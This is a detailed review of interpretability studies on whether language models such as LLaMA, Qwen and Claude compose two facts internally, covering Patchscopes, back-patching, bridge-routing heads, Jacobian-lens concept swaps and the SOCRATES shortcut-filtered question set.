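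To check that information travels from "Imagine" to "is", the researchers used attention knockout, blocking that link in seven neighbouring layers at a time. For questions the model had answered correctly, they counted a block as important if it made the answer wrong. They do not report the knockout results separately, but combine them with results from two ways of finding the bridge at the last position. At least one of the three methods gave a positive result for 78% to 97% of the correctly answered questions. In LLaMA 3 8B, the first positive result came at layer 10 on average, just after the bridge appears at "Imagine".

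In the questions that LLaMA 3 8B missed, the first sign of information transfer came earlier, at about layer 7, although the bridge appeared later. Biran and colleagues infer that the model may move information on before it has finished working out the bridge. But for failed questions they counted any change in the generated text as a positive knockout result. Such a change is easier to produce than turning a right answer into a wrong one, so this criterion alone would make the transfer seem earlier.

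### Back-patching and its many attempts

If the first hop comes too late, giving the model another pass through its earlier layers should help. Back-patching does this by running the same question twice, without telling the model what the bridge entity is. For example, researchers might save the state at "is" after layer 20, run the sentence again, replace the state at "is" after layer 8 with the saved one, and let the model continue.

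They counted a failed question as repaired if any pair of layers produced the right answer. The table shows the share repaired in each model, along with the number of pairs in which the source layer is higher than the target layer:

| Model | Layer pairs | Repaired at end of first entity | Repaired at end of prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 496 | 41% | 42% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 780 | 32% | 36% |
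| LLaMA 3 8B | 496 | 39% | 47% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 3,160 | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 496 | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 630 | 63% | 62% |

Biran and colleagues report no control with states from unrelated text, so their experiment can't show how much of this result comes from trying hundreds of pairs. Such a control matters because the model could recall both facts in every failed question. The right answer may often have ranked second, and almost any disturbance might then move it into first place.

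The number of pairs doesn't fully explain the repairs, since Pythia 6.9B has the fewest pairs and the highest repair rate, while LLaMA 2 13B has more pairs and the lowest rate. The successful pairs also form a pattern. At the end of the prompt, patches worked best from late layers into early ones, and at the end of the first entity they never worked when the target layer was late. The failures at late target layers are weak evidence, because even a meaningless patch would do little with only a few layers left to act on it. The advantage of late source layers at the end of the prompt is harder to attribute to luck, although a state from a much later layer also causes a bigger disturbance.

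Biran and colleagues also report that back-patching kept 100% of the correctly answered questions correct. That figure again counts a question as a success if its answer stays correct with at least one pair of layers, so it doesn't show that back-patching is safe. With a fixed choice of layers, Jan and colleagues' Auto-Patch raised the accuracy of LLaMA 2 7B by about five percentage points, though on different questions and with nearly every position patched. Biran and colleagues say that back-patching is not yet practical because nobody knows the right layers in advance, and that written chains would be far more effective if performance were the only goal.

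Patches at "Imagine" worked best when they came from a low layer, around where the first hop takes place. Biran and colleagues interpret this as the patch giving the model another chance to complete the first hop. If they are right, some failures happen because the first hop never succeeded, rather than because it succeeded too late for the second.

### When the answer appears before the bridge

*Layer-Order Inversion* takes its name from cases where the final answer becomes decodable at a lower layer than the first bridge entity. The researchers behind *Layer-Order Inversion* used the same Patchscope as Biran and colleagues but included questions with three and four hops, from a dataset called MQuAKE. They tested GPT-J and Llama 3 8B on questions where the model answered every single fact and the whole question correctly. For Llama 3 8B, they found:

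| Hops | First bridge entity at end of subject: mean first layer | Final answer at end of question: mean first layer | Questions with the answer strictly earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 37% |
| 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 | 46% |
| 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 | 70% |

The last column covers only questions where the Patchscope found both entities. Inversion becomes more common as hops are added, but a model that works through four hops in order should not reach the fourth entity before the first.

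The researchers write that two-hop questions show no inversion, which is true of the averages, but they counted inversions in 37% of those questions. The bridge appeared before the answer in 57%, and both appeared at the same layer in the rest. The 37% is not strong evidence against the sequential account, because a noisy measurement could easily reverse the order in some questions even if the model always worked in sequence.

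The averages also show inversion in fewer cases than the paper's general claim suggests. GPT-J shows none at any number of hops when the first bridge entity at the subject is compared with the final answer at the end. In Llama 3 8B, the averages show it only for four-hop questions, by 1.4 layers. When the researchers discarded the 90% of Patchscope outputs least similar to the questions, the difference fell to 0.2 layers.

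They applied that filter because hidden states from early layers can produce random continuations, which often mention well-known countries or cities. If the last entity in a long chain is a country more often than the first bridge is, it will seem to appear early just by chance. They also don't describe a test like Biran and colleagues' for questions that a model can still answer when the first entity or relation is removed. Some of the early answers may therefore be guesses at popular entities.

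In place of a fixed sequence, the researchers propose that models recall facts broadly and then select among them. Early feed-forward layers bring up many related entities at once. Recall happens across layers at a single position, as in Geva and colleagues' work on single facts, but the words read so far also prompt it at each new position. By the time the model reaches the end of the question, the words alone may have made the right answer more probable, even if the model has not worked out every bridge entity. Attention in the later layers then extracts the answer. They express this as a sum over possible paths π from question x to answer:

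P(answer | x) = Σ P(π | x) · P(answer | π, x)

One path in the model works through each hop in turn, and another recalls the answer directly. A shortcut occurs when the direct path determines the output. When a model knows the individual facts but gets the combined question wrong, the proposed cause is that it recalls the later entities too weakly early on or extracts the answer too weakly afterwards. Consistent with weak recall, the Patchscope detected those entities less often in failures.

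The sum can fit almost any result because it doesn't specify how much weight each path gets. For example, if the hop-by-hop path gets nearly all the weight, the model behaves just as Biran and colleagues describe. Testing the proposal requires measuring the weights.

### What would separate the two accounts

Several of the best-known results fit both the account in which the model processes its facts in sequence and the one in which it recalls them broadly. Back-patching helps a late first hop under the sequential account and boosts weak early recall under the broad-recall account. Attention knockout stops the bridge entity from reaching the end of the prompt under the sequential account, while under the other it removes context that would have helped the model recall the answer there.

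Written chains do not distinguish the two accounts either, because both predict that writing "John Lennon" improves the answer. According to *Layer-Order Inversion*, the name adds context that makes Ono easier to recall. In the sequential account, it lets the model start the second hop from the first layer. The claim that sequential circuits cannot easily explain written chains therefore seems wrong to the extent that it leaves out this second pass through the layers.

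The order in which entities appear can, in principle, distinguish a sequence of hops from broad recall. For two-hop questions, the averages in both studies favour the sequence, while the four-hop results for Llama 3 8B favour broad recall. But decoding an entity doesn't show that the model used it, whether the entity is an early bridge or an early answer.

Interventions give better evidence. *Layer-Order Inversion* added noise to the subject of a question, copied one of the resulting activations into a normal run, and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. In GPT-J, damage to early layers at the end of the question mattered more than damage at the subject, and the difference grew with the number of hops, as direct recall predicts. In Llama 3 8B, damage at the subject mattered much more. The stronger model therefore seems to depend on what it works out at the subject. This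 is compatible with working through the hops in sequence, even though its four-hop answers become decodable early. But the noise also damages any direct association between the subject and the answer.

Biran and colleagues' data could be used to test more directly why back-patching works. For each failed question, they know the layer at which Lennon first appears at "Imagine" and which source layers give a successful back-patch, but they do not compare the two question by question. If the patch works by supplying Lennon earlier, it should succeed only with states from the layer where he appears or later. If it works by strengthening recall in general, states from lower layers should also succeed. Neither study replaces Lennon with another performer halfway through the layers to see whether the answer changes to that performer's spouse.

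### Getting the bridge to the end of the question

A model may find the bridge entity in time and still give the wrong answer. In *Back Attention*, Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025) looked for the stage where models go wrong on two-hop questions.

They traced the failures with a method they call logit flow, which follows how the model builds up its prediction. For a single fact, they distinguish four stages:

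1. The model adds information to the position of the entity.
2. It extracts attributes of the entity.
3. It adds information to the position of the relation.
4. It extracts the attribute that the relation asks for.

Two-hop questions often went wrong in the fourth stage, where scores for competing answers lowered accuracy. Biran and colleagues instead attribute errors to the second hop starting too late. Both could happen together, since a late second hop leaves fewer layers in which the right answer's score can rise above the others.

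Their remedy, back attention, lets lower layers attend to hidden states from higher layers, which an ordinary transformer cannot do. Back-patching overwrites one state at a layer that the experimenter chooses, whereas back attention is an added component that learns from training what to bring back. With it, a one-layer transformer matched the accuracy of a two-layer one. (Looped models, which run the same layers several times, also give a model more depth without adding layers.)

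In pretrained models, back attention raised accuracy across five datasets and four models. Some of that gain may come from the extra training rather than from access to higher layers. A comparison with ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples could show whether it does. The one-layer result is better evidence that access to higher layers can make up for missing depth, though only in a very small model.

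Kim, Choe and colleagues (2026), in *Bridge Routing Heads*, looked for the parts of the network that carry the bridge entity forward. Each attention layer consists of many heads, which work in parallel and have their own weights. They studied Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, which each have 5,120 heads in total. They tested the models in English, Korean, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish, using only questions that pass shortcut filters like Biran and colleagues' and for which the model gets both single facts right.

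To find the heads, they compared three kinds of question:

- First hop: "What is the country of citizenship of Stephen Harper?"
- Two hops: "What is the capital of the country of citizenship of Stephen Harper?"
- Second hop: "What is the capital of Canada?"

A head that carries the bridge forward should matter for the first two, where the model has to work out Canada for itself, and not for the third, where the question supplies it. The researchers estimated each head's importance I from how strongly a small change in its output would affect the model's error. They put the three estimates on a common scale (written z) and combined them:

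score = z(I first hop) + z(I two hops) − z(I second hop)

Ranking the heads by their importance on the two-hop question alone gives almost the same order as the full score, which also includes two single-hop terms (correlation 0.96). Those terms must largely cancel out, which would happen if much the same heads matter for both kinds of single-fact question. Including them did reduce the number of shared candidates in Llama from 305 to 191. Even so, the score mostly measures how much a head matters for answering two-hop questions, and a head can matter for that without carrying a bridge entity.

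The researchers kept the heads that scored highly in all five languages and whose removal made the right answer less probable, which left 70 heads in Llama and 42 in Qwen. They then replaced the outputs of all these heads at once with their average values, so the outputs no longer varied with the question. In the four languages other than English, the typical probability of the right answer fell to between an eighth and a fifth of its former value in Llama, and to between a third and a half in Qwen. Removing the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers lowered it by at most 5%.

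That is a large effect, but the experiment tested only two-hop questions. If removing these heads hurt performance equally on a one-hop question such as "What is the capital of Canada?", they would be heads for answering factual questions in general. The comparison with random heads does not rule this out, because those heads were not selected for being important to any question.

Strengthening the heads also helped. The researchers doubled the output of the shared group on questions that a model answered correctly in English but not in another language. Llama then answered 37% to 52% of them correctly, depending on the language, and Qwen 12% to 35%. Doubling the output of random heads corrected about 10% for Llama and 5% for Qwen. Unlike back-patching, this intervention used the same setting for every question and had a control for chance improvements. However, it also made Llama fail about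 one in ten of the questions it had answered correctly before, and Qwen about one in eight.

Kim and colleagues conclude that some failures come from giving too little weight to information that the model already has. But they also found that the heads' outputs differed in size by no more than about 1% between successful and failed runs, which complicates this explanation. They acknowledge that the heads may instead send the wrong information in the failed runs. If so, doubling the heads' output might help for some other reason.

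The heads in Llama lie mostly between layers 14 and 38 of 80. In the closely related LLaMA 3 70B, Biran and colleagues found that the bridge appeared at the first entity at layer 27 on average, and that information reached the last position at about layer 29. Two quite different methods point to the same part of the network. It is less certain what the heads carry, because Kim and colleagues did not check the shared heads for the bridge entity. They used Patchscopes to look for it only for smaller groups of heads that serve a single language, and they decoded the hidden state of the whole layer, not the output of the head. The shared heads may therefore carry Canada, or only information about Harper from which later layers compute the answer.

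## Changing the intermediate concept inside Claude

In two studies, Anthropic researchers replaced the bridge entity partway through the layers of Claude, the company's commercial model, and checked whether the answer changed to match. Outsiders can't repeat either study on Claude because its hidden states are private.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The bridge entity is Texas. They used an attribution graph, a diagram of which parts of a model influenced which others on one prompt.

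Single neurons make a poor basis for such a diagram, because most of them respond to many unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a second network to imitate Claude's feed-forward layers with a much larger set of units, which they call features. Only a few features are active at once, and one feature often corresponds to one recognisable concept. The graph then takes four steps:

1. Run Claude on the prompt and record its attention weights and the active features.
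2. Build a replacement model for this prompt. The features stand in for the feed-forward layers, the attention weights stay as recorded, and an error term makes up for whatever the features miss.
3. Calculate how much each active feature directly adds to every later feature and to the output. With attention fixed, these effects simply add up.
4. Drop the weakest connections and group related features by hand.

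In the Dallas graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activate features that favour naming a capital city. The Texas features and the capital-naming features then both raise the probability of "Austin".

To check this in Claude itself, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and inserted California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. Claude then answered "Sacramento". Inserting features for Georgia produced "Atlanta" and inserting features for China produced "Beijing", although some places that are not US states needed a stronger insertion. Evidently, the mechanism that names the capital in Claude can take a different place as input and return that place's capital.

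The graph also contains a direct connection from the Dallas features to features that favour "Austin", without Texas in between. Biran and colleagues tried to filter out this kind of shortcut, but here it operates alongside the two-hop path on the same question. The California swap changed the answer without altering the Dallas features, so the direct connection was too weak to preserve "Austin" once the Texas features were replaced. The swap doesn't show how much each path contributes when the features are left unmodified.

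Lindsey and colleagues note that the graph describes the replacement model, which could reach Claude's answer by a different mechanism, so they tested the graph by making changes to Claude itself. They also got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from those successes. The Dallas graph is good evidence that Claude can use Texas as an intermediate step, but a method that works on a quarter of prompts can't measure how often Claude does so.

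### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, used a simpler tool on newer models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Their Jacobian lens needs no second network. For each layer ℓ, they calculate one matrix:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

Here h(ℓ, t) is the hidden state at position t after layer ℓ, and h(final, t′) is the last layer's hidden state at the same or a later position t′. The derivative is a Jacobian, a table of how much each number in the final state changes when each number in the earlier one changes slightly. The average runs over positions and over 1,000 prompts resembling the text that models learn from. To read a hidden state h, the researchers compute

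lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J(ℓ) · h))

which is the logit lens with J(ℓ) added. (W is again the output vocabulary matrix, and norm the rescaling before it.)

On a single prompt, the Jacobian combines the model's general readiness to output a word with how it is using that word in that prompt. Averaging over many prompts keeps the general part, so a high-ranking word is one that the hidden state tends to make the model output, either immediately or later.

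The correction J(ℓ) helps most in the middle of the network. On a two-hop question with Mars as the bridge and "red" as the answer, the Jacobian lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red" as the layers went up. The logit lens also found Mars and red in the upper layers but returned meaningless fragments below layer 58. (Gurnee and colleagues number layers from 0 to 100, as a percentage of the model's depth.)

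For every token in the vocabulary, the lens supplies one direction at each layer, the matching row of W · J(ℓ). The researchers call these directions J-lens vectors, and they define the J-space as everything that a few of them can add up to:

J-space = all sums a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … in which no a is negative and at most k of them are above zero

The value of k is usually 25 or less. Without that cap, the sums could reach almost any hidden state, because the vocabulary has more tokens than a hidden state has numbers. A hidden state's J-space component is the point in the J-space nearest to it. This component accounts for at most about a tenth of the variation in hidden states, and it has readable content only between roughly layers 38 and 92.

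### From spider to ant

One of their prompts is "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Sonnet 4.5 answers "8", and the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then exchanged spider for ant at every position:

c = V⁺h
h_new = h + V(σ(c) − c)

V holds the J-lens vectors for "spider" and "ant", and its pseudoinverse, V⁺, gives the amount of each vector in the hidden state. The function σ swaps those two amounts, and the rest of the hidden state stays the same. After the swap, the model's top answer was "6", the number of legs on an ant.

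This change is much narrower than overwriting a whole hidden state. It would have left any direct link from web-spinning to "8" largely intact, yet the answer still changed.

Gurnee and colleagues repeated the test on 50 two-hop questions, replacing each bridge with a random one from the same category. The answer that fits the new bridge became the model's top answer on 54% of questions for Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. With only 50 questions, the gap between Haiku and the larger models could be due to chance.

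Luck is less likely to explain these results than those from back-patching, which made hundreds of attempts per question. A swap succeeds only if the model gives one particular wrong answer, chosen beforehand, and a random disturbance would rarely change its answer from 8 legs to 6.

Another concern is that the vector for "ant" may already partly encode "6", in which case the swap would insert the answer and skip the second hop. To test this, the researchers swapped either the bridge or the answer itself at different depths. If the bridge swap worked by carrying the answer along, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. In Sonnet 4.5, the bridge swap took effect about 17% earlier (the median over successful trials), so the model seems to use the bridge before it has the answer.

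In another experiment, they swapped France for China inside the model, using prompts that name France and ask for different facts about it. The model gave China's capital, language and continent. The smuggling explanation would only work here if one vector contained all these answers. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), adds that if Claude kept a separate copy of the country for each kind of question, the edit could have changed at most one answer.

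That reasoning holds for France, but the general result is weaker. Across 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, the swap produced the intended answer in 76 (40%), and doubling its strength raised this to 101 (53%). The swap worked best for countries and worst for number words. It mostly failed where the original concept was already faint in the lens. These prompts name the concept outright, so they test only the second hop.

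### Where the usable bridge sits

Swapping J-lens vectors shows that they can change the answer. It doesn't show that other parts of the hidden state couldn't do so equally well. To compare them, Gurnee and colleagues built a representation of each bridge entity without using the lens. They averaged the hidden states from several prompts that imply the same entity through different clues and ask different things about it, then subtracted the average over all entities. They split the result into its J-space component, which typically held 10–15% of the variance, and the remainder. Then they swapped each part separately on 90 two-hop questions:

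| What the researchers swapped | Answers that followed the new bridge |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors for the two names | 60% |
| J-space component | 61% |
| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with the old bridge's J-space values held fixed | 6% |

The small component produces most of the effect. The remainder apparently acts through later layers, which recover the new entity from it and write that entity into the J-space. When the researchers prevent this, the remainder's effect nearly disappears (last row).

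The lens also provides evidence about the order of steps, which is disputed for open models. Opus 4.5 correctly answered "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49. At the final position, 21 reached the top of the lens at around layer 71, 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only in the last layers. In activation patching, the same depths mattered for the answer. However, all three numbers had been rising together since the early middle layers, which resembles the early broad recall that *Layer-Order Inversion* proposes. This is also a single calculation, and arithmetic may not work like recalling facts.

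### What Claude can do without the J-space

If two-hop answers depend on the J-space, removing it should damage them more than it damages ordinary text prediction. Gurnee and colleagues found the ten most active J-lens vectors at every position across a band of layers and deleted the hidden state's component along each. They left out the vectors for the model's ten most likely next tokens, to avoid deleting the answer itself. They made the removal stronger by widening the band of layers.

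On the 50 two-hop questions, Sonnet 4.5 normally scores close to 100%. Heavy removal took it to nearly zero. Its predictions on ordinary text changed much less, and over a set of fourteen tasks the damage was very uneven:

| Little or no damage, even under heavy removal | Below the level of an intact Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice knowledge questions | Two-hop questions |
| Finding an answer in a given passage | Trivia questions |
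| Judging sentiment | Translation and summarising |
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | Completing analogies |
| Picking the odd one out | Decoding a cipher, writing sonnets |

The researchers interpret this as showing that flexible reasoning needs the J-space and automatic processing doesn't. But in every task in the left column, the answer is already in the prompt or is one of a few fixed labels, while in the right column the model has to produce it. Accuracy also fell on trivia questions, which often need only one fact, so some of the collapse on two-hop questions may come from trouble recalling facts in general. Testing the ablated model on the single facts behind the same 50 questions would separate the two explanations.

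A more controlled experiment holds the information constant and varies the task. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the accompanying question. The swap changed the model's answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo when it was asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but when asked to continue the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish. The results were similar across eight passages. The lens showed the language's name about equally often whether or not the swap had an effect, so someone reading only the lens could not have told which tasks the model was using the name for.

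On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, removal did much less harm when the model wrote out its working than when it answered directly. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model writes down what it would otherwise have to hold in the J-space. This is probably partly right, but the removal rule also interferes less with written working, because it leaves alone the tokens the model is most likely to write next. It therefore keeps "21" when the model is about to write it, but can delete it everywhere when the model works silently and never comes close to writing it.

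### Objections to the lens

Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the lens can name only concepts that have a single token, and they expect this to explain some of their failed swaps. They also treat a hidden state as an unordered collection of words, so a readout of "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model connects them. They can't always make sense of the top words in a readout, and they have no rule for predicting which tasks will need the J-space.

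*Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (Huang and Wang, 2026) describes several attempts by other researchers to improve the method. Gong and colleagues built a version that scores whole names of more than one token. Yan and colleagues found that the averaged Jacobian was noisy. When they kept only the strongest 20% of position pairs, recall of intermediate concepts improved on five of six tasks in the open model Qwen3-8B.

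Blank, Bhatia and Nanda criticized the lens's performance in early layers. Their alternative, the R-lens, replaces ordinary gradients with another measure of influence. It returned fewer irrelevant words and detected some intermediate concepts in earlier layers. If these results hold, the layer where an intermediate concept first appears depends partly on the lens, and so does the claim that the J-space is empty in the first third of the network.

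Gurnee and colleagues acknowledged this possibility and ran a check that doesn't use the lens. They replaced the country name in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" with a blend of two country names. In early layers, the hidden state reflected the proportions of the blend. From about layer 38, it settled close to one country or the other. So something does change in the model at that depth, but this doesn't prove that no usable bridge exists before it.

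Kawada and Kellis studied whether a model accepts an answer that someone supplies to it. They swapped parts of the hidden state between runs in which the model accepted the answer and runs in which it didn't. In Llama and Qwen, swapping the part that the Jacobian lens can reconstruct didn't change the acceptance rate, while swapping the rest lowered it. This is the reverse of the pattern in Claude. The task involves no bridge entity, so the result doesn't contradict the two-hop results, but it does count against any general claim that a model's reasoning passes through the J-space.

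### Flags instead of words

Huang and Wang extended the lens to vision-language models, which take images as well as text. They gave Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model, a picture of a national flag and asked for the country's capital. The country is again an unnamed bridge, but the model has to identify it from the picture.

They began with the swap that Gurnee and colleagues used, exchanging the vectors for the names "Canada" and "Australia". This changed the country the model reported, but not its next reasoning step. The model now said Australia when asked which country the flag represents, but still said Ottawa when asked for the capital.

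They then described each country by a larger set of directions, choosing up to 25 tokens whose vectors best reconstruct the hidden state. For Canada, this set includes "Canadian" and "maple". They also copied the state's whole component along these directions from a run on the Australian flag, instead of exchanging two amounts within one state, and the capital in the answer became Canberra. In a larger test on 50 flags, five directions per country were enough to redirect nearly every capital answer. The broadest set containing only name variants, with about eight directions per country, redirected fewer than half.

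So the second hop seems to use more than the country's name. But copying from another run again raises the possibility that the answer was copied too, because the Australian run has already computed something about Canberra. Huang and Wang reduced this risk by excluding the capitals' names when they chose the directions, but information about Canberra can still lie partly along the directions for other words.

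In 40 further cases, the question required one fact beyond the capital of the flag's country, such as the administrative division that contains the capital or the code of an airport that serves it. The model then needs two bridge entities, the country and its capital. The researchers changed either the country alone or both.

Changing only the country sometimes changed the final answer as intended. Replacing Canada with Greece changed "Ottawa, Ontario" to "Athens, Attica". But replacing Denmark with Jamaica changed the airport code from Copenhagen's CPH to SIN instead of Kingston's KIN. Changing the capital as well produced more of the intended answers with each set of directions the researchers used, and replacing the entire hidden state produced all of them.

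If the new country always led the model to the new capital, changing the capital too would add nothing. The improvement therefore suggests that the model sometimes fails to get from the new country to the new capital, or that the old capital still affects the answer in some other way. The improvement could also come from replacing more of the hidden state, since changing both entities does that and replacing all of it always works. A comparison that changes the country's directions and as many unrelated directions as the capital has would show how much of the gain comes from the capital.

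### How often models take this route

A successful swap is strong evidence that the later layers respond to the bridge entity. When inserting "ant" produces 6 and inserting "China" produces Beijing, the model must be computing its answer at least partly from the inserted concept.

The 70% figure may overstate or understate how often Claude answers two-hop questions by way of the bridge. Replacing the spider with an ant may force the model onto a route it would otherwise have used only weakly, alongside a shortcut, which would make 70% too high. The figure could also be too low, because a swap fails when the J-lens vector for a word doesn't match the model's own representation of the concept, as Ottawa's persistence in the flag test illustrates. The questions also aren't a random sample. The researchers chose ones with a known bridge, and Sonnet 4.5 answers nearly all of them correctly, so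 the results don't show how well models do on broader sets of questions.

The position of the swap in the prompt also matters. Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, as summarised by Huang and Wang, swapped concepts in questions much like the Dallas one. They could read the state or country both at the city's name and at the end of the prompt, but swapping it at the city's name redirected the answer more often. By the end of the prompt, the model may already have done much of the second hop.

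Huang and Wang come closest to measuring how much a model relies on the bridge. They ran each flag question twice, once with the flag and once with a plain grey image that left the model unable to answer. Then they moved the country's component from each run to the other, using up to 35 directions. Putting it into the grey run recovered the right capital in about 85% of cases. Taking it out of the flag run usually did no harm, and the component was both sufficient and necessary in only 15% of cases.

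The country component is thus nearly always enough for Qwen3-VL-8B to find the capital, but the model can usually find the capital without it. The model may have a direct link from the flag to the capital, like the one from Dallas to Austin, or it may represent the country partly in directions that the researchers didn't replace. They repeated the test with 25 directions on nine models from three families, and in each family the larger models needed the country component for fewer answers.

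## How often models answer correctly without a written chain

The swaps in Claude and Qwen show that a model can reach an answer through the bridge entity, but not how often it does so. Counting a model's correct answers to many two-hop questions, with written chains forbidden, gives a useful estimate only if the model has to take both hops to answer correctly.

Suppose someone asks a model which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, and the model answers "United States". It may have recalled her birth year, 1984, and then the host of the 1984 Games. But it could also have answered without representing 1984 at all, either because many documents mention both Johansson, who is American, and the United States, or because "United States" is a likely answer to almost any question that asks for a country. A model relying on either association would give the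 same answer about the Winter Olympics, which would be wrong because Yugoslavia hosted the 1984 Winter Games.

The Johansson example comes from *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024), a later study by the same five researchers who measured entity recall in LLaMA 2. For this study they built SOCRATES, a set of 7,232 two-hop questions meant to rule out both kinds of shortcut.

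### Choosing questions without shortcuts

The questions combine pairs of facts from Wikidata. The researchers selected them in four steps:

1. They looked for facts that are well known separately but that people rarely combine in writing, such as a person's birth year and that year's Nobel laureate in chemistry. They left out facts that change over time, such as who runs a company.
2. They dropped questions where another well-known fact links the first entity to the answer. The Johansson question fails here, because the host country is also her country of birth.
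3. They dropped questions where the first entity's name gives away the bridge, as "University of Washington" does for the United States. To find these, they asked GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to guess the country from the name, and removed the question if either model succeeded.
4. They searched 4.8 billion documents from six public training corpora and removed every question whose first entity and answer appear in the same document, under any of their recorded names.

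About 100,000 questions reached the fourth step and about 32,000 passed it. The researchers then reduced the number of questions about years, which far outnumbered the others.

The document search is an estimate, because the companies behind most of the tested models don't publish their training data. But it is strict, because one shared document among billions was enough to remove a question, even though it would hardly teach a model to link two names. By the same standard, Yang and colleagues found that 85% of the questions in Compositional Celebrities, a set by Press and colleagues, are open to a shortcut. The figure was 100% for questions about the capital of a celebrity's country.

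To see how much the precautions matter, they made a second set of questions with nearly the same mix of types but no filters, and scored it without removing guesses. The average score was about three times as high. Because both the questions and the scoring changed, the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

The search can't detect indirect associations. The researchers give the example of a question that links the Royal University of Law and Economics, in Cambodia, to the country's anthem, "Nokor Reach". Even if no document mentions both, some may mention the university alongside "Phnom Penh" or "Khmer", and others may mention those words alongside the anthem. A model could then answer correctly without identifying the country as Cambodia.

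For one model, OLMo 7B, the researchers could search the training text because its developers have published it. They also had 557 copies of the model saved during training. Among questions whose first entity and answer never appeared together in that text, OLMo knew both single facts for 110 at some point in training, and it answered 13 of those correctly at some point. For 12 of the 13, it answered the two-hop question correctly only after it had learned both facts, which is the expected order if the model combines them. With 557 copies, however, the model could have answered a question correctly once by luck. To reduce this risk, the researchers excluded any question that one of the copies seemed able to guess.

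### Removing guesses and calculating the score

Some answers are so popular that a model may give them regardless of the question. To find these cases, the researchers followed Biran and colleagues in asking each question again with information missing. One version of the Olympics question replaces Johansson's name with "the person", and the other refers to "the year" without specifying which one.

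The researchers excluded a question for any model that answered the full question correctly and also gave the right answer to either version. For example, Qwen 2 72B correctly named Albert Einstein as the physics laureate for 1921, the birth year of the Norwegian actress Turid Balke. But it also completed "In the year, the Nobel Prize in Physics was awarded to" with Einstein, so its answer to the full question didn't count.

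To prevent a written chain, the researchers told the models to fill in a blank without explaining. Some models still wrote the bridge entity ("1984, United States") or listed several possible answers, so the researchers excluded those cases too. Latent composability is the share of correct answers among the remaining questions for which a model knows both single facts. Composability with a written chain is the same share when the model is told to explain step by step before answering.

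The rule for guesses can only lower the score, because a question that the model gets wrong stays in the calculation even if the model would have answered it correctly with the person's name removed. If a model answers 10 of 100 questions correctly and 4 of those look like guesses, its score falls from 10% to 6 out of 96, or about 6%. Some of those four may have been real two-hop answers that happened to be popular, as Einstein may have been for Qwen.

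### Countries and years

The researchers tested 41 models. These are the results of the two best without a written chain:

| Questions | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| All | 8.4% | 7.6% |
| Bridge is a country | 82.6% | 84.5% |
| Bridge is a year | 6.7% | 5.7% |

The overall figures are low because 6,975 of the 7,232 questions (96%) have a year as the bridge, and only 166 have a country. The rest have cities or universities, with too few questions for reliable scores. With equal numbers of country and year questions, GPT-4o would have scored about 45%. The overall score therefore reflects which questions survived the filters more than how well GPT-4o combines facts. The difference between country and year questions is far too large to be due to chance, even with so few country questions.

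With a written chain, GPT-4o's composability was 92.8% over the whole set, and the models' scores differed much less between countries and years. Model size also made more difference with a chain than without one. The models answered almost no question correctly without a chain but incorrectly with one.

Yang and colleagues cite two results to support their view that a written chain helps mainly because it puts the bridge entity into the text. When they told Claude 3.5 Sonnet to think step by step only internally, and hinted that it should work out the bridge first, it still scored 6.1%. In 96% of its failures with a written chain, Claude had written the wrong bridge. Both results fit their explanation, though the first shows only that an instruction can't make a model do silently what it does in writing.

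The wrong bridges are surprising because the score covers only questions for which the model gave the right bridge when asked for it directly. Evidently, a model that recalls a fact under one phrasing may not recall it under another. This may also explain some of the failures without a written chain. But the model rarely fails with a written chain and usually fails on year questions without one, so most of the failures without a chain need another explanation.

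### Whether the bridge is there

The researchers used Patchscopes on Mistral 7B, a small open model, to look for the bridge entity in the hidden states at the end of descriptions such as "the year Scarlett Johansson was born". The model produced the bridge entity more often for country questions than for year questions, although it could recall both single facts in each case.

This suggests that many year questions fail at the first hop. But *Layer-Order Inversion* warns that a Patchscope can produce a well-known country by accident. It is less likely to produce a particular year that way. Yang and colleagues removed one obvious source of error by replacing "Syria" in the standard Patchscope prompt with the computer game StarCraft. The new prompt still describes an "American actor" and a "South Korean multinational corporation", and its examples are all names, not numbers. Running the Patchscope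 on hidden states from unrelated questions would show how often countries and years appear by accident.

Mistral 7B is also much weaker than the models that scored over 80%, so its results wouldn't show whether GPT-4o represents birth years internally but can't use them.

### Why countries might be easier

Models may be guessing the country from the name. The third selection step should have removed most such cases, and the researchers give Natalie Portman, born in Israel, as an example of someone who passes it. But the two models used for guessing in that step were weaker than the best ones tested, so GPT-4o may be able to guess the country from some names when GPT-3.5 Turbo can't.

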